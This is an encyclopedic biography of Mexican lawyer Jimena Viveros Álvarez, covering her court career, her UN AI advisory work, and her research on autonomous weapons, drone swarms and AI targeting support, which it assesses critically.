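# Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez: Mexican Lawyer and International Adviser on AI Governance

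## Legal training, international courts and Mexican public service

Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez is a Mexican international lawyer who writes and advises on artificial intelligence in war and on international rules for AI. In October 2023, while she was chief of staff to a justice of Mexico's Supreme Court, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her to his High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The body delivered its recommendations on governing AI in September 2024. She also sits on the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body, and has founded a consultancy and a foundation.

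Most public information about her earlier career comes from profiles on the websites of organisations she works with. The fullest is *Jimena Viveros*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who want limits on robotic weapons. *GC REAIM Commissioner*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), shares whole paragraphs with it almost word for word. Viveros probably supplied the text herself. This is normal for expert profiles and no reason to disbelieve them, but it makes their agreement weak evidence that they are accurate. Of her earlier jobs, only the one at the Supreme Court has a clear official record.

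### Education

Viveros earned her law degree at the Universidad Iberoamericana, a private Jesuit university in Mexico City. She then earned an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at Leiden University in the Netherlands, specializing in public international law, which governs relations between states. Her ICRAC profile gives no year for either degree. She had not yet finished her doctorate at Cologne when the profile was published.

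Loretta Ortiz Ahlf, the justice Viveros later worked for, spent decades at the same Mexican university. *Loretta Ortiz Ahlf Curriculum vitae*, which Mexico's electoral institute (INE) put online when Ortiz stood in the 2025 judicial elections, lists her as teaching public international law there from 1981 and running the law department from April 1998 to May 2007. Neither woman's CV confirms whether Viveros was her student.

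### International courts and field missions

Viveros's CV lists the International Criminal Court and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, both seated in The Hague, as well as the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression when national courts are unable or unwilling to do so. The other two were temporary. The UN Security Council set up the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993 to try crimes from the wars there, and the Rwanda tribunal tried those responsible for the 1994 genocide. The Rwanda tribunal closed at the end of 2015 and the Yugoslavia tribunal two years later, so she must have worked at each before then.

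Much of these courts' work is applying international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and it binds every side in a war, whoever started it. Attackers may target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is what it appears to be. Serious violations of these rules can be war crimes, which an international court may try.

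The third Hague institution is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a disarmament agency rather than a court. Its inspectors verify that states party to the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their stockpiles, and visit chemical plants to check that nobody is making new weapons.

Viveros's post in Colombia began in 2016 at the earliest. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army that had fought the state for half a century, made peace that year and handed its weapons to UN observers in 2017. ICRAC says Viveros worked at the UN Verification Mission in Colombia "for the disarmament of the FARC", but this description combines two missions. The UN Mission in Colombia collected the weapons. The Verification Mission replaced it in September 2017 and monitored the former fighters' safety and their return to civilian life. Viveros may have served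 in both missions, or ICRAC may be using the later name for the earlier one.

ICRAC also lists the "Lebanese Supreme Court", presumably the Court of Cassation, Lebanon's highest court for ordinary civil and criminal cases. The list ends with unnamed non-governmental organisations in Kenya, Cambodia and Palestine.

Neither ICRAC nor HCSS gives a job title, start date or length of service for any of these international posts. International courts take on interns and visiting professionals as well as permanent lawyers, and a phrase like "her international experience includes" could describe any of them. *Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez*, a page by the agency Cyber Security Speakers, places her in "prominent roles" at the courts and the OPCW, but it names no role either, and the agency has a commercial interest in promoting her. The profiles do indicate that she had worked inside several of the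 bodies that enforce the laws of war before she began writing about autonomous weapons.

Of these experiences, Viveros gives most importance to her time in Palestine, where she went with an NGO when she was "literally turning 20". She discussed it in June 2025 with Kevin Maloney of the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, in the interview *Empowerment, Ownership, & Agency* (2025). She told him that she had grown up in several countries, and she named Palestine when he asked whether any moment abroad had opened her eyes in a way that connected to her present work. A young international lawyer thinks she has the world figured out, she said, and then arrives somewhere where "every single law is broken" and nobody does anything about it. By her account, the impunity, more than the violence, pushed her to take part instead of watching.

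She gave this account many years later, in an interview about values, and people often tidy such stories. At about twenty she was probably still a student, since a Mexican law degree usually takes four or five years. Still, her complaint was specific, that rules existed, people broke them, and no one was held accountable. She also concluded that problems look different from a distance and that anyone who works on them should return to the field now and then. The profiles suggest that she did, at least in Colombia.

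### Government posts in Mexico

In Mexico, Viveros worked for both the executive and the judiciary. ICRAC lists "senior national leadership positions" at two institutions, both "at the level of Director General". A director general in the Mexican federal government runs one directorate of a ministry and usually ranks two or three levels below the minister. ICRAC does not specify which directorates she ran, or whether she ran any.

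One of her posts was at the federal Ministry of Security and Civilian Protection. The ministry was created at the end of 2018, when President Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office, so she must have worked there after that.

The other was at the Procuraduría Fiscal de la Federación, which ICRAC calls the "Federal Tax and Finance Prosecutor's Office". It is the legal arm of the finance ministry, which is why other profiles simply say she worked at the Ministry of Finance. Its lawyers advise the ministry, defend it in court and file the complaints that start tax-crime cases, but the attorney general's office prosecutes those cases, so the English name is slightly misleading.

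She also worked at the Federal Judicial Council, which administered the federal courts below the Supreme Court until a reform abolished it in 2025. The council appointed and disciplined judges and managed the courts' budgets. The order of her public service jobs is uncertain. *Jimena Viveros*, an expert profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the council first, then security, then finance. If the list is in reverse chronological order, as CVs often are, she started in finance and joined the council last.

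The only firm dates for this period come from Ortiz's career. According to the CV that INE published, she sat on the Federal Judicial Council from 20 November 2019 to 11 December 2021 and joined the Supreme Court the next day. ICRAC lists the court and the council together as places where Viveros was "Chief of Staff and Head Legal Advisor". She may have worked for Ortiz at both and moved to the court with her, but the council had seven members, and no profile identifies the one Viveros served.

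### Chief of staff to Justice Ortiz

Ortiz was a natural employer for an international lawyer. Her textbook on public international law first came out in 1989 and reached a fifth edition in 2021. López Obrador had nominated her to the Supreme Court twice without success. Riviera Maya News' *Loretta Ortiz Ahlf elected new Minister of the Supreme Court* reports that the Senate elected her on the third attempt with 92 of 114 votes. Minutes of a ceremonial sitting published by the Supreme Court (SCJN, 2022) date the Senate's decision to 23 November 2021. Viveros therefore cannot have been her chief of staff at the court before mid-December 2021. Viveros held the post by October 2023, but the profiles do not show when she began.

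A justice's office at the Mexican court is called a *ponencia*, from the word for presenting a case. The court assigns each case to one justice, whose office studies the file and writes a proposed ruling. The justice presents the proposal to the other justices, who debate it and vote. Law clerks do most of the drafting. One former clerk says in a CV on INE's candidate site that they were responsible for the proposed rulings in cases on the rights of women, children and adolescents.

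These offices are large. SCJN's *Estructura Ocupacional* (2026), a staff list for Ortiz's office, has more than seventy posts below the justice. Twelve are for senior law clerks and their deputies, and the rest range from junior legal staff to administrators and office assistants.

The chief of staff, or *coordinadora de ponencia*, runs the justice's office and oversees the drafting of rulings. She assigns cases to the clerks, checks their drafts before the justice sees them and keeps the work on schedule for the court's sittings. The full Spanish title translates roughly as "coordinating law clerk", so the holder is a senior lawyer as well as a manager. This probably explains the second half of the English title Viveros uses, "Chief of Staff and Head Legal Advisor". The 2026 staff list has no separate post of head legal adviser, so the two English titles seem to describe one job.

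The chief of staff post ranks immediately below the court's directors general and one step above its 114 ordinary law clerks, according to a table in SCJN (2016). However, the justices' offices have no internal hierarchy and every post answers directly to the justice, according to a note in SCJN's *Ponencia de la Ministra Lenia Batres Guadarrama* (2025). A chief of staff's authority to send a draft back to a clerk therefore comes from the justice. The justice also makes the final decision on a proposal, so Ortiz's rulings are poor evidence of what Viveros thinks, and her profiles do not mention any that she worked on.

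SCJN's *Varios CT-VT/A-20-2024* (2024), a decision by the court's transparency committee on a request for information, officially confirms that she held the job. In the request, dated 6 May 2024, the applicant called her Coordinadora de Ponencia to Justice Ortiz. The committee did not correct this title in its decision of 5 June and treated her as a public servant of the court, and the personnel office reported searching her file.

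Two books may also date from this period. Ortiz's CV includes a 2022 book on Mexico's electricity industry and access to electricity as a human right, and a 2023 book on how the Supreme Court's rulings protect social rights, such as health and housing. Cyber Security Speakers lists the same two titles among Viveros's publications. Ortiz describes herself as co-author ("coautora") of both but names no one else, and the agency names no co-author. The two women probably wrote the books together, perhaps with others, though the title pages would be needed to confirm this. If they did, Viveros was probably working with Ortiz by 2022, which would put her arrival at the court early in the possible range.

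### When she left the court

The evidence on her departure from the court is unclear. The *Author* page that collects her articles on Opinio Juris, an international law blog, carries two short biographies of her. The one attached to an April 2024 article describes her as currently chief of staff, while the one from November 2024 lists her UN, GC REAIM and OECD roles and does not mention the court.

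That would suggest she left between spring and autumn, but the OECD's *Jimena Viveros*, a speaker page for an event in December 2024, still lists her as chief of staff to Ortiz. It also lists her as managing director and chief executive of IQuilibriumAI, her consultancy. She could have held both positions for a while. But the passage about the court closely resembles the April one, so a simpler explanation is that someone put a new job title above an old biography, as event organisers often do. The OECD's expert profile, which is undated but evidently later, uses the word "previously" for the court post.

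The court's staff list shows that on 31 January 2026 Ortiz's chief of staff was Victor Manuel Miranda Leyva, and Viveros was not listed anywhere in the office. She therefore left between June 2024, when the transparency committee still treated her as a member of staff, and January 2026. The best guess is the second half of 2024, mainly because of the omission from the November biography.

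## Research on autonomous weapons and AI in targeting

While still working for the Mexican judiciary, Viveros began publishing on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. In her early writing, she asks who is responsible when an attack by such a weapon breaks the laws of war. In 2024 she turned to drone swarms, and then to software that recommends targets to soldiers.

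### The doctorate at Cologne

Viveros is writing a doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne under Claus Kreß, a professor of international criminal law who directs the university's Institute for International Peace and Security Law. In a footnote to *La inteligencia artificial y la responsabilidad internacional de los Estados* (2022), an article on AI and the international responsibility of states, she wrote that the thesis was at the time about the implications of AI and autonomous weapons for international law and armed conflict.

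In the same footnote, she calls herself *coordinadora de ponencia* to Loretta Ortiz at the Federal Judicial Council, so she already worked for Ortiz before Ortiz joined the Supreme Court. She probably wrote the article before Ortiz left the council in December 2021, although the journal issue covers the second half of 2022.

Later descriptions of the thesis are broader. Her ICRAC profile, which dates from 2025 or later, describes the subject as the effect of AI and autonomous weapons on the law and policy of international peace and security, with proposals for global governance. Her biography for *The prerequisite for AI global governance*, an article on the Global South, is probably more recent. It describes the thesis as being about "harmonising AI governance across civilian and military domains" and does not mention weapons.

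One line in a biography is weak evidence that a thesis has changed, but her other work has moved in the same direction. In July 2026 she published *Piercing the Veil*, which argues that separate systems of rules for civilian and military AI are untenable. She writes that modern conflicts blur the line between war and peace, and she starts from the premise that all of international law applies.

She does not seem to have finished the doctorate. The biography with the Global South article still describes her as "completing" it, and the short biography with the July 2026 article does not mention a doctorate.

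### Early publications and the accountability gap

Viveros's first book on the subject was *Autonomous weapons systems: The Accountability Conundrum* (2021), which the Legal Research Institute of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) published in a series of technical opinions on matters of national importance. The English edition has 108 pages, and the Spanish edition, *Sistemas de armas autónomas* (2021), has 113. UNAM's database credits a three-page prologue to Pruneda Gross and González Martín (2021), so her profiles are not the only evidence for the book.

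ICRAC also lists *The Ultimate and Perhaps the Last Paradigm Shift – Artificial Intelligence*, which Wolters Kluwer published in English and Spanish in 2021, and *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Use of Force*, which Ethics Press published in 2023. The 2022 article contains her full argument about responsibility.

That argument depends on how much control a human keeps over a weapon. In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which she published on Opinio Juris in April 2024, Viveros distinguishes three levels:

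- **In the loop:** the system needs human input to select a target and act.
- **On the loop:** a human supervises the system and approves its actions.
- **Off the loop:** the system selects and attacks targets with no human intervention. She also calls this full autonomy.

Her middle level is a little unusual. If a human must approve each action, the system is hard to tell apart from one with a human in the loop. Most writers use the middle level to describe a weapon that can act by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) still count such a weapon as autonomous in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), because it does not need an operator in order to work, even though one may be able to override it.

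The less control humans have over a weapon, the harder it is to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful attack, a problem lawyers call the accountability gap. No court can punish a machine, and the people involved may not have chosen or foreseen what it did.

In the 2022 article, Viveros examines the gap as a problem of state responsibility. A state is responsible for a wrongful act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. States act through people, such as soldiers, officials and others under their control. Viveros argues that AI weakens this link because control passes between programmers, commanders and operators as a system moves from design to use, and because nobody can fully reconstruct why the system made a particular decision.

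She then draws on a 2021 lecture by the legal scholar Bérénice Boutin to examine when the system's conduct can be attributed to a state. Attribution is easy if an agent of the state had real and direct control. If the operator's supervision was only a formality, it depends on who else had control. A programmer or manufacturer may be too remote from the state, but the conduct could be attributed through the leaders who decided to deploy the system. If no human had any control, the state would be responsible only if the law treated the system as a state agent. Viveros rejects this idea because it treats a machine as a person.

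Her main solution is to hold states responsible for what they failed to do beforehand, because they have a duty to prevent harm as well as not to cause it. She cites the 1979 occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, even for the period before Iran endorsed the occupation. Similarly, a state that buys an AI weapon without checking that it can be used lawfully would be responsible for its own negligence, whether a person or the weapon chose the target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a legal review of new weapons, and Viveros would add risk assessments, export controls and supervision of private developers.

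She acknowledges that under this solution, a state that took reasonable precautions is not responsible for harm that happens anyway. She therefore suggests considering strict liability, an idea she borrows from environmental law. It would make a state answer for the risk it took even if it was careful. A state that sent an autonomous weapon into an area where it knew there were civilians could then be liable for their injuries.

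The gap is probably narrower for states than she suggests. A soldier who launches an autonomous weapon acts for the state even without understanding the software, and Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require some guilty state of mind, and an operator whose weapon unexpectedly attacks civilians may not have had one.

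Other lawyers doubt that the rules have a gap. Rodríguez Bustamante, an independent researcher writing in a journal of the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru, argues that the difficulty is practical, because opaque technology and a long chain of actors make it hard to prove who did what. Viveros is closer to this view than her terminology suggests, since most of the remedies she proposes are duties that states already have.

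### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In the April 2024 article, Viveros argues that large drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction (WMD). She defines a swarm as a group of drones that share information and act as one, not merely a large number of drones. She mentions a 2016 US test of 103 Perdix drones and Israel's use in May 2021 of a swarm that located Hamas militants for ground-launched missiles. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) highlights the growing resources that China and Russia put into swarming drones.

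Viveros starts from the definition of weapons of mass destruction in a 1977 UN General Assembly resolution. It covers nuclear, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the others on the list. But the definition does not explain what separates these weapons from conventional ones, so she looks for criteria in two dissenting opinions at the International Court of Justice.

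When the court gave its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, Judge Shahabuddeen wrote that the weapons were unacceptable because a single use could "kill millions" and because they could not meet the standards of humanitarian law. Judge Cançado Trindade, dissenting in a 2016 case on nuclear disarmament, wrote that WMD cause unnecessary suffering and that nobody can confine their effects to military targets. Viveros takes two tests from these opinions, enormous destructive power and indiscriminate effect.

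She argues that swarms meet the first because they can grow. A swarm of a few drones is not a WMD, but a swarm of thousands could reach any threshold for mass destruction, whatever munitions it carries. Growth also leads to the second, because no operator could follow thousands of drones. Human control then fails, the swarm becomes unpredictable, and its attacks become indiscriminate and disproportionate. She expects that such a weapon would never pass an Article 36 review.

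She gives an example of how a small error could spread. One drone mistakes a school bus for a military target and sends this information to other drones, which accept it and attack other school buses.

As a rough calculation, suppose a hundred drones see the same bus, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a target. If the whole swarm attacks whenever any one drone reports a target, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the swarm attacks only when most drones agree, the chance is almost zero. So communication can multiply errors or correct them, depending on the design. In practice the drones would probably run the same software and make the same mistakes, so voting would help less than the calculation suggests.

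Viveros admits that the WMD label would not create an immediate general ban, but she expects the stigma to deter states and build support for a treaty. Under the label, the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, which forbid placing WMD in orbit or on the ocean floor, would immediately apply to swarms. She also argues that using a large swarm would probably lead to war crimes in an armed conflict and, in peacetime, would meet the "widespread attack" element of crimes against humanity.

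The argument has several weak steps. Dissenting opinions are not the court's decisions. In 1996 the majority found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. In 2016 the court found that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not rule on the weapons. Shahabuddeen's standard also fits swarms poorly. Several thousand drones carrying small explosives could kill a great many people, but not millions, so the munitions matter a lot, despite what Viveros writes.

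A swarm's size does not prove that it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Commanders can limit an attack without steering every drone by restricting the swarm to a certain area, time or type of target. A thousand drones that attack only warships on the open sea may threaten few civilians. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the military ethics journal *Ethik und Militär*, makes a similar point about autonomous weapons in general. It argues that unreliability limits where, when and how an armed force may use them, but does not justify a blanket conclusion, because the user and the setting matter too. Viveros has good grounds for worrying about large swarms in cities, but she has not shown that every large swarm is inherently indiscriminate.

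Viveros's conclusion about criminal liability is even weaker. Crimes against humanity require an attack directed against a civilian population. She replies that a court may infer this from the use of an indiscriminate weapon. That argument could succeed against a commander who released a swarm over a town, but it would be less convincing if the swarm had malfunctioned. Malfunctions are central to her case, so the accountability gap she describes makes her own conclusion harder to support.

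Zachary Kallenborn, an American security consultant, had already made most of this case for classing swarms as WMD in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point and in *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020). He relied on the same UN definition and two properties, and he pointed to the same space and seabed treaties. He also used a version of the bus example, in which one drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military transports and passes the error on.

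Kallenborn's version is narrower and easier to defend. It covers only armed, fully autonomous swarms, whereas Viveros's definition also includes swarms in which a human controls each drone from the ground. His rule of thumb is a thousand drones, each carrying as much explosive as a hand grenade, though he admits that the number is arbitrary. He compares swarms to chemical weapons and perhaps small nuclear ones, and calls them "plausibly" WMD. In the Modern War Institute article, he also acknowledges that air defences, or even nets, could reduce the harm, and that targets are easier to tell apart at sea.

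Kallenborn also sees a political effect that Viveros leaves out. Calling swarms WMD might deter governments from using them, but it might also give other governments a reason to go to war. In a 2012 poll he cites, 17% of Americans supported military intervention in Syria, but 63% said they would support it if Syria used chemical weapons against civilians.

### AI decision support in targeting

In a September 2024 post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Viveros argued that armed forces should not rely on AI decision support systems to identify, select or attack targets. These systems analyse data and recommend targets or actions, but unlike with autonomous weapons, a human makes the final decision.

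She also argues that a system trained on unrepresentative data might single out members of an ethnic group, treat all civilian men as fighters, or mistake a social connection for military involvement. In her hypothetical example, software that finds an enemy commander's helpers by tracking calls, photographs, social media and places they visit could flag someone who merely went to the same school as the commander.

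Better data would not remove every problem. AI can be brittle, meaning that it fails on inputs unlike its training data. In another version of Viveros's school bus example, enemy fighters unlawfully use one bus or ambulance, and the system classifies all buses and ambulances as legitimate targets. AI can also hallucinate patterns or objects that do not exist, and an enemy can feed it inputs designed to mislead it. Developers increasingly train models on other models' output, which makes errors harder to trace and creates what Viveros calls a black box within a black box.

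The human who makes the final decision is supposed to catch such errors, but Viveros doubts that this will happen because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it properly. The problem is worse if the software produces targets faster than people can examine them, because human control may then amount to no more than pressing a button. Even a low error rate can then lead to many deaths. At 5%, a list of 20,000 targets contains a thousand mistakes, compared with ten in a list of 200.

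This is why she thinks AI in targeting decisions could affect "far more lives" than autonomous weapons, especially in cities. Her claim about scale is plausible, but she gives no casualty figures for either technology. The comparison also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun note that landmines are sometimes included, and mines have killed civilians for generations.

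Viveros Álvarez begins by opposing reliance on these tools, but her conclusion is less strict. She demands human judgment throughout every operation and legal reviews as rigorous as those for weapons, which are conditions an army could meet while still using the tools.

Supporters of decision support reply that it can protect civilians by combining more information than a human team can read, detecting people near a target, or identifying a building as a hospital. A better-informed commander might cancel a strike or choose a smaller bomb. People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after American personnel mistook an aid worker's car for a threat, and the military's own investigation partly blamed confirmation bias. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI-assisted and unassisted targeting under the same orders. Viveros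 shows that the software is fallible, but this does not establish that it makes targeting worse.

Research since her post supports her concern about human judgment more than it supports a total rejection. Blanchard and Bruun argue that autonomous weapons and AI decision support carry different kinds of risk. An autonomous weapon acts only when a mission is under way, and its mistakes can kill directly. Decision support can also shape earlier stages, such as choosing goals and drawing up target lists, but it causes harm only if people act on its mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun accept that decision support is meant to improve targeting, and they recommend that states consider separate international talks on it.

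The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo are more critical. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), they study Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. They reject the common assumption that the tools are harmless aids, arguing that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can displace people from decisions with legal consequences.

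Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) extends the evidence to the war in Iran, where a US-led air campaign began on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale, while some critics blamed over-reliance on it for targeting errors and civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use time pressure it created as an excuse for skipping precautions. It wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

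These cases make the danger of speed much less hypothetical than it was when Viveros wrote. They do not show how many deaths the software caused, because commanders also decide how much checking to require and how much civilian harm to accept.

### The treaty she wanted by 2026

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to agree on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Viveros ended her article on drone swarms by supporting the call and its deadline, and proposed that the treaty also ban drone swarms.

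States will miss the deadline, although they have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In Viveros Álvarez's view, the most important result by 2024 was a set of principles from 2019 affirming that humans remain responsible for the use of such weapons. The convention's review conference in November 2026 was a chance to go further. Just before it opened, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

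On 20 November the conference decided to continue drafting but did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. A group of experts will work on the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a protocol however many states support it.

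## Member of the UN advisory body on AI, 2023–2024

Viveros was still running Justice Ortiz's office when she joined the UN Advisory Body. Guterres announced its creation at a press conference in New York on 26 October 2023. *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), which the UN published that day, lists her as "Chief of Staff and Head Legal Advisor" to Ortiz.

### Members and mandate

The list has 39 names, which fits the 38 members and one secretary in the body's terms of reference. Several worked for technology companies, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and James Manyika of Google. Manyika co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI. Others came from governments, universities and civil society, among them two Chinese professors, the head of a Russian university's AI centre, and Jaan Tallinn,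 who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

Viveros was the only Mexican member. Her background in the laws of war was unusual in a group of mostly technologists, officials and academics, but another member, Amandeep Singh Gill, also knew the field. Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, according to a later UN page, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

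Guterres chose the members from government nominations and a public call for candidates. They were to analyse how the world might govern AI and make recommendations in two reports, the first due by the end of 2023 and the second by 31 August 2024. The terms of reference allowed the second report to cover the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. Guterres had supported the idea in June 2023, so the question of an agency, which Viveros later wrote about, was part of the body's work from the start.

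Members served in a personal capacity, so Viveros did not speak for Mexico or its Supreme Court. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point in it. It is good evidence of what the group could agree on, but nobody can attribute a particular sentence or recommendation to Viveros.

### The work on peace and security

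Viveros was the body's "Co-Lead for Peace and Security", according to her ICRAC profile. The final report does not confirm this. Its membership list identifies the two co-chairs and two co-rapporteurs but lists no special role for her. This is only weak evidence against the title, because the body could set up working groups and the list does not identify any working group leaders.

If she did co-lead the subject, her work probably included the three "deep dives" on peace and security, consultations with outside experts held on 12 April, 29 April and 20 May 2024. No other subject had more than two. United Nations University's *Conversation Series* also advertised a public talk by her on the subject in Tokyo in July 2024.

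Of the 348 experts from 68 countries who answered the body's survey, 75% were concerned or very concerned that harm from states' use of AI in armed conflict would grow over the next 18 months. Only damage to information, such as disinformation, worried more of them (78%).

The final report covers military AI in a one-page box. The members warned that it could start new arms races, make it easier to go to war, and end up in the hands of criminals and terrorists. They wrote that machines should not make decisions to kill, and wanted clear red lines against unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. They counted 120 states that supported the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and urged states to follow up on it. Their other proposals included legal and technical reviews, shared testing methods, and independent advisory boards for military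 AI.

Much of this matches what Viveros had published under her own name, especially the treaty deadline and the legal reviews. But these positions were common among people who wanted limits on such weapons, so the overlap does not show that she wrote the box. Her more distinctive ideas are missing. The members did not call drone swarms weapons of mass destruction, and their red line covers autonomous targeting but not software that recommends targets to a human.

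None of the body's seven recommendations deals with military AI. The members specified that the UN office they proposed should focus on civilian uses. Viveros rejected this division between civilian and military AI two months later.

### The records request at the Supreme Court

On 6 May 2024 someone used Mexico's transparency system to ask the Supreme Court eight questions about Viveros's UN role. Anyone may file such a request, and the questions are not evidence that she did anything wrong. The applicant wanted to know:

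- whether she had told Ortiz and the personnel office about the appointment in writing;
- whether she did UN work in office hours, with approval, and had completed the procedure for holding a second role;
- who worked directly with her, and whether they helped with the UN work;
- whether the court's misconduct investigators had opened an inquiry into her over such help, and whether Ortiz had approved it;
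- whether she had travelled abroad for the UN, and what leave or pay deductions applied, particularly on four dates between November 2023 and March 2024;
- whether her absences had affected the work of Ortiz's office;
- whether she had claimed travel expenses from the court for the four dates;
- whether Ortiz had given written permission for the use of staff posts, pay and expenses in connection with the AI work.

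The transparency committee answered on 5 June in the decision that SCJN published. It declined to treat the questions about office hours, staff help, Ortiz's approval, travel and absences as requests for information, because answering them would have required the court to comment on alleged conduct rather than provide documents. It accepted the personnel office's link to a public staff list as the answer to the question about her colleagues' names. The budget office had found no travel expenses for her on the four dates.

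Neither Ortiz's office nor the personnel office had a written notice of the appointment or written permission from Ortiz, and the committee confirmed that no such documents existed. Their absence does not show that Ortiz was unaware of the role, which the UN had announced publicly with Ortiz's name in the entry. Ortiz's office added that independent experts serve UN bodies on an honorary, unpaid basis.

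The committee would not say whether any investigation existed, to protect privacy and the presumption of innocence. It would have given the same answer if there had never been one, so the answer doesn't indicate whether there was one. The committee made no finding about Viveros's conduct.

### Seven recommendations and their results

The body published its final report on 19 September 2024. It recommended:

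1. **A scientific panel** of independent experts to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. **A policy dialogue**, twice a year, in which governments and others would compare ways of governing AI.
3. **A standards exchange** to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and identify gaps.
4. **A capacity development network** of training centres offering expertise, computing power and data.
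5. **A global fund** to help countries that cannot afford these resources.
6. **A data framework** with common principles for the data used to train AI.
7. **An AI office** in the UN Secretariat to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

In June 2025 Viveros told the Carnegie Council that the seven recommendations "were adopted at the Summit of the Future", which overstates what happened. The summit met in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024, only days after the report came out. Governments had been negotiating the summit's agreement on technology, the Global Digital Compact, for months, so they could hardly have adopted the report as a package.

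In the compact, governments firmly committed to two of the seven recommendations, the scientific panel and the dialogue. They asked Guterres to suggest options for voluntary financing of AI training and resources, taking the proposed fund into account, but did not create the fund. On standards, they called on existing organisations to cooperate. They gave data governance to a working group of an existing UN commission and asked Guterres to propose an office for digital technology. In the same interview, Viveros qualified her statement by saying that countries were still discussing the panel and the dialogue.

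She also said that the small AI office had existed since 1 January 2025, with Gill as its head. That office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which grew out of Gill's earlier office and covers much more than AI.

The panel and the dialogue took longer, and the General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025. Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?* reports that Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. *The artificial intelligence we want*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, credits the Advisory Body's recommendations for the creation of both. The panel assesses existing research on AI and has no power to make or enforce rules.

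In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Guterres told the members when he convened them that they were "in a race against time", according to Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks*. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, which is half as often as the Advisory Body wanted. SDG News' *H.E. Egriselda López and H.E. Rein Tammsaar*, an opinion piece about two diplomats involved, argues that the dialogue could become more than another UN meeting if its organisers design it well.

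### The case for an "AI Guardian"

Viveros called for something much stronger in *Why Should the UN "Govern AI for Humanity"*, published on Opinio Juris in November 2024. She proposed an "AI Guardian", a central international authority with powers to monitor, verify and enforce rules on AI.

She argues that existing efforts to govern AI are fragmented. She lists more than twenty, from the European Union's AI Act to regional declarations on autonomous weapons, and argues that their overlaps and contradictions leave gaps that people can exploit. Most of the countries behind these efforts are rich. The UN Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, including 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, had joined none.

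Her second complaint is that most of these commitments are not binding and depend on the goodwill of governments and technology companies. In practice companies regulate themselves, which Viveros Álvarez regards as a conflict of interest. Her list includes exceptions, since the AI Act is binding law and the Council of Europe's AI convention binds the states that ratify it, but neither applies worldwide.

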